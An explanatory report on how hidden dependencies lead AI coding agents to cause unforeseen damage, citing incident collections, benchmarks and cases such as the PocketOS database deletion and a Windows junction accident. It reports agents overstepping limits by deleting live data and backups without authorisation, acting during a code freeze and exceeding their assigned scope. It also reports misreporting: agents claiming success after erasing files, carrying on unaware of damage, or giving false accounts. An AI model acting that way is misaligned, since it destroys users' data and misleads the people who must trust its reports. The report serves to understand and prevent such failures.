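# Hidden software and infrastructure dependencies as a cause of unforeseen side effects from AI agents

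## What is a hidden dependency, and why does an agent miss it?

A typical program reads configuration files, calls functions from packages that other people wrote, takes data from a database and shares its servers with other programs. Anything that stops working correctly when one of these things changes is a *dependent* of that thing. A dependent may be a program, a scheduled job, an online service, or a person who opens the same report every Monday. A *hidden dependency* is a link between a thing and its dependent that whoever changes the thing does not know about at the time. Programmers and system administrators have long broken one another's work through such links. AI agents now make the same kinds of change, such as deleting files, editing settings, upgrading packages and altering database tables, often with nobody reading each command as it runs.

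### What an agent can observe

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which engineers call a *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. From the source code of eleven coding harnesses, it identifies seven parts, including a loop, a set of tools, rules about which commands need permission, and a way to ration the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The smallest of the eleven does all this in roughly 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, the command line (the *shell*).

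The user describes a task, and the harness passes the description to the model with a list of available tools. The model answers with a command. The harness runs it, sometimes after asking the user, and returns the output to the model, which writes the next command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can go through hundreds of these rounds, and that an agent on someone's own computer usually acts with all of that person's privileges.

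An agent can change a great deal, but it sees only the files it opens in the *repository* (the project's folder of code), the text its shell commands print, and the responses from any databases or cloud services its credentials let it access. Many commands print almost nothing when they succeed, and a short build command may run any script. Zhong and colleagues report that one agent announced "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file.

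An agent can also miss a dependency because of how it searches. None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied finds code by similarity of meaning. They rely on text search, file-name patterns, parsers that read the structure of code, and notes that people leave in the project. A text search finds a dependent only if the dependent contains the string and lies in a folder that the search covers. *Agentic Dependency Transformations* (2026), an exploratory case study of the Python web framework Flask, reports that an agent with extra context listed substantially more dependencies to change than one that had to search the repository. Its audit found no evidence that the agent had inspected the packages installed on the machine. Runs that asked for an inventory also produced more entries than runs that asked for removals. A handful of runs on one project is weak evidence, but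 the task was to find what a program relies on, which is easier than finding what relies on the program.

### Links that point one way

Finding what depends on a component is harder than finding what the component depends on, for people as well as AI agents, because a dependency is usually recorded only in the code or report that has it. A file of code usually begins by naming the modules it imports, but those modules don't list the files that import them. Similarly, a report names the database column it reads, but the column's definition contains no reference to the report.

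*Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998) bases its definition of a hidden dependency on this asymmetry. Typically, A points to B but B has no pointer back. Its everyday examples are web links, where the owner of a page can't tell from the page who links to it, and spreadsheets, where you can see which cells a formula uses but not which formulas use a cell. Such links are often also *local*, meaning that each shows only the next step, so finding out what a change will eventually affect requires following the trail link by link. The effort this takes, called the *search cost*, grows with the length of the trail, the number of branches and the work needed at each link. People are tempted to guess and hope when the trail is long and branching. An agent doing the same search has to run commands and use up context.

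Some one-way links are unavoidable, because the publisher of a public package cannot know who will download it. Green and Blackwell also warn against rushing to remove hidden dependencies, because one-way links are quick to make and change, which suits early drafting. The problems come later, when somebody modifies the finished thing. They give the example of the "dot files" in which Unix programs keep their preferences. These files fill up a user's directory, nobody remembers what most of them are for, and people hesitate to delete any in case some program crashes without it. An agent asked to tidy that directory finds the same files but lacks the owner's memory of what has gone wrong before.

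### Overlooked, out of reach, unrecorded

What would have revealed a hidden dependency varies, and so does the remedy.

Some dependents are *overlooked*, meaning the agent could have found them but did not look. Suppose an agent moves a function into a new file, and a second script in the same repository still imports it from the old file. A more diligent agent would have found that script with one text search.

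Other dependencies are *out of reach* because they are recorded somewhere the agent cannot access. For example, a finance team's dashboard might read the orders table through a query stored in the team's own repository. If an agent working on the ordering system cannot open that repository, it will not find the dependency, however carefully it searches. More access would help if the agent used it.

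The remaining dependents are *unrecorded*. For example, an accountant copies figures every quarter from a file that a server exports overnight, but no code, ticket or diagram mentions her. A more careful search or wider access would not turn up a record of her use, because none exists. Someone has to ask around, watch who uses the file, or wait for a complaint.

A dependency that an agent could not have found can later become findable. If the accountant notes in the shared documentation that she depends on the file, an agent that later breaks that dependency has overlooked it. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a script that assembles a file name from pieces while it runs. The link is in the code, but a search for the full name won't find it, so the agent would have to read or run the script to see it. A diligent agent could still find this dependency, but with much more work.

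Experiments show that agents often overlook dependencies. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 tasks, mostly from 115 real repositories. Some were like the one just described, in which the agent must move a function and update every file that imports it. Reviewing the runs by hand, they found that agents missed files that referenced the moved function. On file-management tasks, the rate at which agents failed to read the right files ranged from 18.5% for the best combination of model and harness to 67.5% for the worst. This measure also counts agents that opened *more* files than the task required, and the models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. *Update from Hell* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested agents on package upgrades. Of 1,262 failed runs, 460 ended in an incomplete migration, in which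 an agent might correctly identify what had changed in the package but still miss helper functions or calls in the repository.

Telling an agent to be diligent has a limited effect. When Do and colleagues added written rules, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files, reading failures fell from 52% to 39% in one harness but only from 60% to 56% in another. Combining the rules with purpose-built tools, including one that traces references, reduced the rates to 21% and 44%, respectively. The remaining errors included dependencies that extended beyond the direct imports the tools had listed.

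Cloud infrastructure is the clearest example of a setting where dependents are out of an agent's reach. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes companies in which one team manages the network, another the computing capacity and a third the security rules. Each team, and each agent working for it, sees only its own part of the system, but its commands act on resources that all the teams share. Tools that manage infrastructure from description files have the same limit, since they track the resources in their own workflow and miss changes made through other workflows. The paper's authors are building the coordination system it argues for, so they have reason to stress the problem, but large organisations commonly divide access this way.

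Agents can perform much better when they can see what their commands changed. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a copy of a business system with more than 4,000 automatic rules that the agents could not see. In the standard setting, an agent received only the reply to each command. When it also received an audit log of every database field that had changed, task success rose by a factor of up to seven. The log showed the effects of the rules after the fact, but not the rules themselves. The paper acknowledges that real companies often cannot supply such logs because they are slow and costly and need elevated permissions.

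### A simple model

Let x be a change, such as dropping one column from a table. Write D(x) for the set of all dependents that x can affect, directly or through others. Engineers call this set the *blast radius* of the change. Write K(x) for the dependents that the agent knows of when it acts. The unforeseen side effects then come from the remainder:

H(x) = D(x) − K(x)

that is, the members of D(x) that are not in K(x).

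Suppose a column has 12 dependents and the agent has found 9 of them. Three are unknown. Not every dependent breaks at every change, so say that each unknown one breaks with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All three survive with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance of at least one surprise is therefore

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or about 66%.

An agent that knows three quarters of the dependents still has about a 66% chance of breaking something unexpectedly. Finding one more dependent would lower the chance to 51%, and finding two more would lower it to 30%. The risk grows as the agent makes more changes. The chance that four such changes all pass without a surprise is 0.343⁴, a little over 1%.

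The three unknown dependents may not fail independently. If they all read the column through a shared query, either all three break or none do. The chance of a surprise then drops to 30%, but any surprise involves three broken dependents. The expected number of breakages is still 0.9.

D(x) depends on the type of change as well as the thing being changed. Adding a column to a table, for example, usually affects fewer dependents than renaming one. K(x) can also include dependents that the agent suspects but that do not exist. These mistakes waste time but cause no damage. The model does not cover cases where an agent knows about a dependent but misjudges whether the change will break it.

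The idea is older than AI agents. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) uses the software researcher Bohner's terms for "change impact analysis": the parts that a change could affect, the parts that an analysis predicts it will affect, and the parts that it does affect. Affected parts missing from the prediction are false negatives, and they are the members of H(x) that broke.

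Because D(x) includes indirect dependents, one missing link can conceal everything behind it. A simulation in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) shows how quickly this adds up. When the researchers hid 10% of the links in a system and treated them as absent, the analysis missed 13% of what it should have included. With 20% hidden it missed 38%, and with 40% hidden, 62%. Marking the doubtful links as unresolved avoided these omissions, at the price of about three undecided components per run at the highest level. But that option requires knowing where the doubtful links are. An agent that has never heard of the finance team's dashboard has no link to mark. (How to draw up a map of dependencies, and how complete one can be, is a large subject of its own.)

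### Other causes of the same damage

Only some of the damage that agents do comes from hidden dependencies, and a broken service looks the same whatever broke it. A useful test is to imagine that, just before acting, the agent had a complete list of everything that depends on what it *meant* to change. If the damage came from a hidden dependency, the list would have contained the information the agent lacked.

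A list of what depends on a target doesn't help an agent that acts on the wrong target. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". The agent did not quote or escape the character, so the shell interpreted it as shorthand for the user's home directory, and the command deleted that directory. Even a complete list of what relied on the file would not have shown what relied on the home directory.

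The list also doesn't help when an agent ignores an instruction. If the user has written "do not touch the export folder" and the agent empties it anyway, the agent already had the information it needed. A related failure is closer to a hidden dependency. In a long session, the harness condenses earlier text to save context, and an instruction can be lost. Zhong and colleagues found this in 28 of the 290 public reports they analysed. If the lost instruction was the agent's only evidence that somebody used the folder, K(x) shrinks during the job and a known dependent becomes a hidden one.

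An agent may also know that an action will cause harm and take it anyway. For example, it might read a comment saying that the billing job uses a table, then drop the table to complete a migration. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly distinguishes honest mistakes about the blast radius, such as assuming a shared resource is a test one, from overeager actions beyond what the user would approve. More information about dependents prevents honest mistakes, but cases where the agent knows the harm call for limits on what it may do.

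In practice the causes overlap, and the records don't separate them well. Zhong and colleagues' list of causes has no category for a dependent that nobody had thought of, so their counts cannot show how common this cause is.

### Loud, silent and delayed breakage

What happens after the change depends on whether any sign of the failure reaches the agent while it is still at work.

*Loud* breakage produces such a sign: a test fails, or a command returns an error. If the agent reads the sign correctly, it can reverse the change and lose only a few minutes. In one of the Flask runs in *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, a broad set of tests failed, but the agent judged the failure unrelated to its change and relied on a narrower set to finish the job. It may have been right, but an agent with an incomplete K(x) is poorly equipped to judge what is unrelated. Errors from cloud providers are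 also hard to interpret, according to Li and colleagues, because a rejected command may indicate a hidden dependency, outdated information, an exhausted quota or a conflict with someone else's operation, and the caller has to work out which.

In *silent* breakage, the failure has already happened and nothing reports it to the agent. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee after checking that his security clearance is high enough for both. One hidden rule lowers an employee's clearance by a level once he holds more than three items. Another then takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than he has left. Each assignment is valid when the agent makes it and returns a success message, so the agent moves on, while the employee's clearance no longer covers equipment he already had.

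Whether a failure is silent also depends on who is observing. If an agent's change makes the finance team's dashboard go blank, the finance team notices, but the agent doesn't, because it runs only the tests in its own repository, and they pass.

*Delayed* breakage happens after the agent finishes. A server may read its configuration only when it restarts, and the job that needs a deleted file may run on the first of the month. No check of the present state catches this, since everything still works. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately in 83% and later in 10%. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people report an agent only after connecting the damage to it. If the monthly job fails three weeks after the deletion, whoever investigates may have no reason to think of the agent's session.

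## What damage have coding agents done to systems they could not fully see?

Most public knowledge about damage by coding agents comes from complaints by people whose files or databases have disappeared. They often post these as bug reports, called *issues*, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Two research teams systematically collected such reports in 2026. They found severe damage, much of it outside the project the agent was working on, but we can't tell from their counts how often a hidden dependency was the cause.

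### Two collections of complaints

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code, for safety failures. Three language models selected 789 issues by vote, and human annotators confirmed 547 of them. The study included harm that arose in ordinary work and excluded deliberate attacks. One incident could receive several labels.

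In 134 of the 547 incidents (24.5%), an agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation, which the authors call a destructive operation. In 24 (4.4%), an agent corrupted the environment by altering the operating system or the deployment process so that the machine or the process stopped working. The authors found system degradation in 411 incidents (75%) and data loss in 170 (31%), and rated 326 incidents as high or critical in severity.

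The gap between 24 and 411 arises because environment corruption is a narrow label for one kind of action, while system degradation covers almost anything that left software working worse, including crashes in code the agent had just written. Neither number measures how often something broke because it relied on what the agent had changed.

Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for more than 65% of the incidents. Bug fixing involved 77 destructive operations and setup 65, though some incidents presumably belong to both tasks. Documentation work had 46 incidents and optimisation 18. The authors acknowledge that their data can't show whether fixing bugs is riskier than writing documentation, although some of the paper's wording suggests it is. Nobody knows how many bug fixes went well, and developers may simply ask agents to fix bugs far more often. The severity figures allow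 a slightly better comparison. Among reported failures, 65% in bug fixing and 68% in setup were high or critical, while more than half in optimisation and documentation were less severe.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers assessed impact using 207 of the reports, of which 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

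In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project folder. Leaked secrets such as passwords made up 13% of reports; these leaks can be very harmful but do not in themselves break any program. The other 29% involved system files or the user's other files. Hidden dependencies matter most for these files, which the project's own tests don't cover. In one report, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the whole toolchain, the compilers and related programs that turn source code into working software. Any other project that used the same toolchain would have stopped building too.

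In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of events in 11%. Among reports with information on recovery, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

The 40% is probably too high for accidents overall, since someone who restores a file in one minute has little reason to write about it. The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that lets users review and undo an agent's changes, so they have some interest in showing that existing tools recover badly. Still, the 68% is hard to explain away. Most of these agents kept building on damage they hadn't noticed.

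We can't add the two collections together because both rely heavily on GitHub issues about some of the same tools in overlapping periods, so they probably share incidents. Both also end in early 2026 and mostly involve models that have since been replaced, so some failures may already be rarer. Al Hasan and Biswas tracked "contextual forgetting", in which an agent loses track of the project's state or of earlier instructions. Their monthly count fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. They suggest that models with longer context windows may explain the drop, but the reports don't record model versions consistently enough to check.

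### Nobody has counted hidden dependencies

Zhong and colleagues and Al Hasan and Biswas also classified causes, but neither team has a category for dependents that the agent didn't know about. Al Hasan and Biswas use seven contributing factors. The most common, in 244 incidents, is that the agent put its main task ahead of the user's explicit constraints. Two others are more closely related to hidden dependencies. In "tool and API misconfiguration" (134 incidents), the agent relies on what it learned in training and doesn't check the environment it is working in. In "contextual retrieval failure" (105), it works from an outdated picture of the system. Both groups also include other kinds of failure, and hidden dependencies could have caused incidents in any of the seven, so the counts give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many incidents hidden dependencies caused.

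Broken dependencies appear in the study only as a result of an agent's actions. One of its examples of environment corruption is an agent that restructured a project without permission during a migration and broke dependencies across the workspace. We can't tell from that label whether the agent had failed to look for those dependencies or had seen them and gone ahead.

Zhong and colleagues sort causes by who or what failed: the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, with some reports counted more than once. Their closest category to hidden dependencies is "wrong scope" (50 reports), where the agent understands the task but does more than the user asked. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Going beyond the request like this may break something the agent didn't know about, but it would be a mistake even if nothing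 depended on the files.

The share of agent damage caused by hidden dependencies is unknown. Estimating it would require knowing what the agent had read before it acted, and public reports rarely include a full record of the session. Damage from this cause is also probably especially underreported, since the people affected may never connect it to an agent.

Even detailed reports can be hard to classify. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers, by adding code and leaving the existing code alone. The agent ignored that instruction and edited a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent also added a package for Amazon's storage service without checking that it would run on Cloudflare. The package needed a component that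 was missing there, and the live system crashed. This second failure did involve a missed dependency, but the dependency belonged to the agent's new code, so a list of everything that relied on the old code wouldn't have revealed it.

Another report describes a near miss in which an agent read a notes file that was eight days out of date, concluded that a website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. The report attributes this to poor retrieval and hallucination. By the test set out earlier, it is also an overlooked dependency, because a list of what depended on that code would have shown a live site using it. The incident can reasonably go under either heading, which is another reason to treat the published categories with caution.

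### PocketOS

The clearest public case of an agent misjudging what depended on the thing it deleted happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events in a post on X, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* retells. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the live system for testing changes. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, or virtual disk, at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, so one call to Railway's programming interface (API) deleted both.

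The agent missed the volume's links to the live system and to the backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. According to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee pointed out to another customer that the documentation also described deletion through the API as permanent.

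The warning about backups was therefore in writing, and the agent could presumably have looked up which environments used the volume, so both dependencies count as overlooked. The agent apparently meant to delete something that only staging used, but a complete list of what relied on the volume would have included the live database and every backup.

A missed dependency was only one cause. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its standing rules warned against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. As Computing quotes it, that rule is about commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, so read literally it doesn't cover deleting a disk. The agent's own explanation applied it to the deletion anyway, and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) treats the case as a plain breach of the rule. If the agent had asked first, it would have done no harm,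 however little it knew about the volume. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, says both that the agent took deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated and that it had no real sense of how far the damage could spread.

People had missed the link to the backups as well. Crane called the warning "buried" in the documentation, and the newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old. Railway's own tools could also have misled a careful engineer who knew only the web dashboard. The company explained in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* that customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions now have the same 48-hour window. A reply in the forum thread *What are best practices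 for backing up the production data?*, apparently from Railway staff, adds that the company is separating backups from volumes.

Railway confirms that an agent deleted a production database using a token that was valid for the whole account. The staging task, the mismatched credential, the agent's rules and its explanation rest on Crane's account alone. Even if reported accurately, the explanation is weak evidence, because a language model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer that may not match what led to the command. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 incidents in which an agent claimed, without evidence, to have done or investigated something.

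Many later accounts seem to derive from the same post, so they add little evidence. Railway recovered the data, although the entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists significant data loss in a text marked as AI-generated. Computing reports that the recovery took two days, while SecureWorld reports that it took about an hour, using disaster backups that Railway kept on separate storage. Both may be right if the restoration was quick but started late. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. In the meantime, he spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

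### Similar damage from other causes

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Al Hasan and Biswas note that it did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and after running unauthorised commands. The result was similar to that at PocketOS, but here the agent ignored an instruction, so a better map of dependencies would have made little difference.

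In a less famous case, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo says in the post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that he asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. He says the old disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. Railway did not reply in the thread, so this rests entirely on the user's word. By his account, the agent clearly exceeded its task, which was only to analyse the error. The case can't be classified because it is unclear whether the agent knew what was on the disk.

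Press reports linked a December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool. Amazon publicly rejected that account. While the cause is disputed, the interruption is poor evidence for or against hidden dependencies.

An agent that doesn't check the existing system can also waste money without breaking anything. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent didn't check how big the data was or what was already running, so it chose a database costing $375 a month for 35 MB of data and duplicated existing services. Because no program failed, the developer found out only six months later, from a bill of $2,400.

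### How often do agents break working code?

Complaints can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent changed something and all went well. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures a narrower rate, which is how often agents break behaviour in the repository they are working on.

One study drew 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python repositories. Each request corresponds to a change that human developers once made, together with the tests they wrote for it. Language models turned those tests into a written specification, which the agent receives without ever seeing the tests. When the agent submits its work, a grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, along with the repository's original tests. The agent isn't told the result. The next request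 opens a fresh conversation, on whatever code the agent has left behind. A test that passed before a request and fails after it counts as a regression. If the human developers later abandoned a behaviour, the grader stops requiring it.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The share of attempts with at least one regression ranged from 22.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, to 42.8% for Kimi K3. On average, only 51% of attempts ended with every test passing.

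The risk at any single request was small. In the first attempts, 1,403 of 55,545 graded requests broke a test that had been passing, which is about 2.5%. But small risks add up over a long job. If each request had a 2.5% chance of causing a regression, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 20 requests would be

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

The average across the ten models was about 35%, a little lower than the formula predicts, presumably because regressions cluster in certain chains. A developer who sees nothing break after one request has learned very little about what will happen over twenty.

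The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. A language model labelled the cause of each failure. Among the failures it labelled as regressions, 1,251 involved an existing test that stopped passing. In 1,111 of these, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, and in 126 only the repository's original tests broke. Two possible reasons, which the figures don't separate, are that the agent could run the original tests while the tests for its earlier requests were hidden from it, and that consecutive requests tend to touch the same code.

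In one failure, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (small wrappers that alter how a function behaves) that it had added itself at request 8, in a conversation it no longer had. It searched the project's history for anything that might rely on the existing design, found that the latest commit had only just added the decorators, and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. After it redesigned them, two tests from request 8 failed.

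Most of these dependencies count as overlooked, as the term is used here, because the agent could have read the code in the repository. The decorator case is less clear-cut because the agent did look, but the specification explaining the decorators' purpose was lost with the old conversation. A human developer would probably have remembered writing the decorators.

The benchmark leaves out dependents that are out of reach, such as a dashboard in another team's repository, or unrecorded, such as an accountant's spreadsheet. Counting them would raise the rate. On the other hand, a hidden test may protect a detail that no real user relies on, and in practice many agents keep notes or work through several requests in one conversation. Many of the repositories are also small.

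Some of the failures were probably the benchmark's fault. Across all 4,787 failed requests, including those that merely failed to deliver the new feature, the first judging model labeled a third as possible benchmark faults, usually because a hidden test seemed to require more than the specification said. A second model then re-ran those failures and the unlabeled ones, 1,733 in total. It attributed 795 to the test and 743 to the agent, and left 195 undecided. By that count, the benchmark was at fault in about one in six of all the failures. These labels are rough. In an earlier check, two judging models chose the same label only 55% of the time, and no human reviewed the final labels.

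Unfair tests are probably less of a problem for regressions than for failures to deliver a new feature, since the agent's own code had already passed the test that later broke. They can still produce a regression if they check a detail that the specification never required, because an agent may get that detail right by luck and later change it in good faith. The researchers removed 14 chains after finding tests that assumed the human developers' way of writing the code, but they may not have found every such test.

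The agents rarely noticed their mistakes. They ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but when those tests passed, the new feature still failed its hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The agents were testing what they had written, which might not be what the request demanded. Mistakes also tended to persist, with only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passing again, depending on the model.

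Unnoticed mistakes made later work more likely to fail. Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests twice, once on code containing such a mistake and once on the human developers' correct code. The models failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code, although the difference for one of the three could be due to chance.

In a final experiment, the agent was told after each failed request that verification had failed, but not why, and was given one chance to repair its work. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model, but the share with at least one regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points. The agents were changing code again without knowing what was wrong with it, and some of their repairs broke other things.

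## How can deleting files break programs the agent never opened?

Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark counts only what breaks inside one repository. Deleting a file can do harm well outside it, because an operating system doesn't record which programs rely on a file. It stores the file's size, owner, dates and location, and it can list the programs that have the file open at that moment, but not those that will need it later. When an agent deletes a file with the Unix command `rm`, the command succeeds silently whether or not other programs depend on the file.

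Deleting files can break programs that have nothing to do with the agent's task if those programs use the same files. In mid-August 2026, Claude Code rewrote files in a public folder that all of the developer Dave Winer's projects use. His sites went down, and users told him (Scripting News, *The real AI security issue*, 2026). Deleting the files would have had the same effect. Winer thinks the agent misjudged the limits he had set on where it could write, so a list of everything that used the folder might not have stopped it.

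### Links and junctions

A *symbolic link* is an entry in a folder that stores the path of another file or folder. A program that opens the link normally gets the target. Windows also has *junctions*, which do the same for folders. Burkhalter (2024), in *RFR*, describes a junction as an empty directory with an attached record that holds the target's full path. Junctions are common, partly because any user can create one, while symbolic links on Windows normally require extra privileges. Windows also creates some junctions in every user's home directory.

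If an agent deletes the target of a symbolic link, the link remains but points to nothing, and any program that uses it fails. The target has no record of the links that point to it, so the agent can't find the links by inspecting it. The agent could check where every link on the disk points, but that would miss links on other machines that use the same disk over a network.

An agent emptying a folder can also delete files elsewhere if the folder contains a link to another location. A script that treats the link as an ordinary folder will follow it and delete the files at the other end. Listing links first (`find . -type l` on Unix, `dir /AL /S` on Windows) would show whether the folder contains any, but a tool that lists only symbolic links would miss junctions.

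This problem predates AI agents. In 2017 a Windows user told the Git mailing list that `git clean`, which removes files that Git doesn't track, had deleted tracked source files from a module his project used. Ardill (2017), in *git clean -fdx deletes tracked files*, quotes a reply from someone who tried the same steps on Linux and lost no tracked files. If `git clean` followed a link on Windows, that would explain both results.

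Finding an identical copy of a file doesn't guarantee that the file is safe to delete. *The Symlink Trap*, by timetobuildbob, describes a script that deleted files if an identical copy existed in another folder. Several of the apparent duplicates were links into that folder, so the script was comparing the folder with itself, and it deleted ten tracked files.

### 55,550 files in 103 seconds

The largest published accident of this kind happened in September 2026. A developer had asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, but the last required rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote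 a script to clear out the old mirror.

The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, as Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains, and the junctions led back to the live project. The script went through them. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, or about 540 a second. The agent had meant to delete 7,332 of them, and the other

55,550 − 7,332 = 48,218

were live. They included most of the project's Git history, which Git keeps in an ordinary folder next to the code. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but the stored contents were gone. The developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly, so he had no remote copy to restore from.

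Press accounts differ on whether the script guarded against links. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent failed to recognise the junctions as pointers and followed them. TechRadar's other article reports that the script had safeguards, but they protected only the junctions themselves, not the folders nested below. Centrum.cz reports that the Python script was meant not to follow symbolic links, which junctions technically are not. The developer has deleted the original Reddit post, but the article describing the safeguards quotes an archived copy. That is a reason to give its version more weight, though all three accounts rest on one person's story.

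A known quirk of Python could reconcile them. Holmquist (2015), in *os.walk always follows Windows junctions*, reported that Python's usual function for going through a folder and everything beneath it enters junctions even when told not to follow links. Python's standard test for a link also returned "false" for a junction. Another user confirmed in 2019 that the function still did this in Python 3.8. A script that relied on it could have entered all 614 junctions even with link-following switched off. If the script also had a check that stopped it from deleting the junctions themselves, it would still have deleted the folders on the other side, because those are ordinary folders that no test for links would catch. This is a conjecture, because the accounts describe the script without showing its code.

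Python already had a safer way to delete a whole folder, the standard function `shutil.rmtree`. It had once followed junctions too, but by 2021 it treated them as links, according to Sun (2021) in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*. Python's *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction* later gave programmers a dedicated test for junctions.

Anthropic had also fixed a similar problem before. Its release notes, published by July 2026, list a fix for Claude Code on Windows, which had been deleting files outside a *worktree* (a separate working copy of a repository) when it removed a worktree containing a junction or link. Claude Code now deletes only the link. The fix applies to Claude Code's own clean-up of worktrees, but in September the agent was running a script it had written itself. Claude Code also has checks meant to keep a session inside its worktree. According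 to Anthropic's documentation, they examine the path of an edit, the folder a command runs in and the text of the command, but do not track which files a shell command writes.

This case is on the border between a hidden dependency and a wrong target. The live project relied on the files that the script deleted, but the agent meant to delete the mirror. A list of what depended on the mirror might well have been empty, because the links ran from the mirror to the live project. Under either label, the agent overlooked where the mirror's own folders led, which it could have found with one command.

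### Jobs and services that start by themselves

On Unix systems, a program called cron runs jobs at set times. Each user's jobs are listed in a table stored in a system folder outside any repository. A line in the table might schedule a project's script for 2 a.m. on the first of each month. An agent tidying the project sees that no other file calls the script, concludes that it is dead code and deletes it.

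The command `crontab -l` lists the current user's scheduled cron jobs, but not other users' jobs, system-wide jobs, or timers run by systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines. `systemctl list-timers` shows the systemd timers, and Windows has a separate list in Task Scheduler. Even a complete list usually includes only the script that each job starts, so the agent has to open every script to learn which files it reads. Jobs on other machines won't appear in any of these lists.

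Service definitions, the short files that tell systemd how to start programs that should always be running, such as web servers, cause similar trouble. They name the program, the folder to run it in and often a settings file. Searching the definitions for a file's path finds direct mentions but misses services that start a wrapper script that reads the file. Some definitions put a hyphen before the settings file's name, which makes the file optional. If an agent deletes that file, the service still starts, but without its settings and without logging a warning.

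### Files that no code names

Some programs build a file path from pieces while they run, such as a folder, the current month and ".csv". A search for the full file name finds nothing, though a search for a fragment might. An agent can also run the program under a tracing tool such as `strace`, which prints every file the program tries to open. The trace covers only that run, so a trace in June would miss a file that the program reads only at the end of the year.

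Relative paths can also mislead an agent, because the file they point to depends on the starting directory. *How Claude Code Broke My Git Worktree* sets up a small website project in which Claude Code is supposed to stay inside its own worktree. A build script contains a relative path that leads out of the worktree, so running the script changes a file in the main copy of the project.

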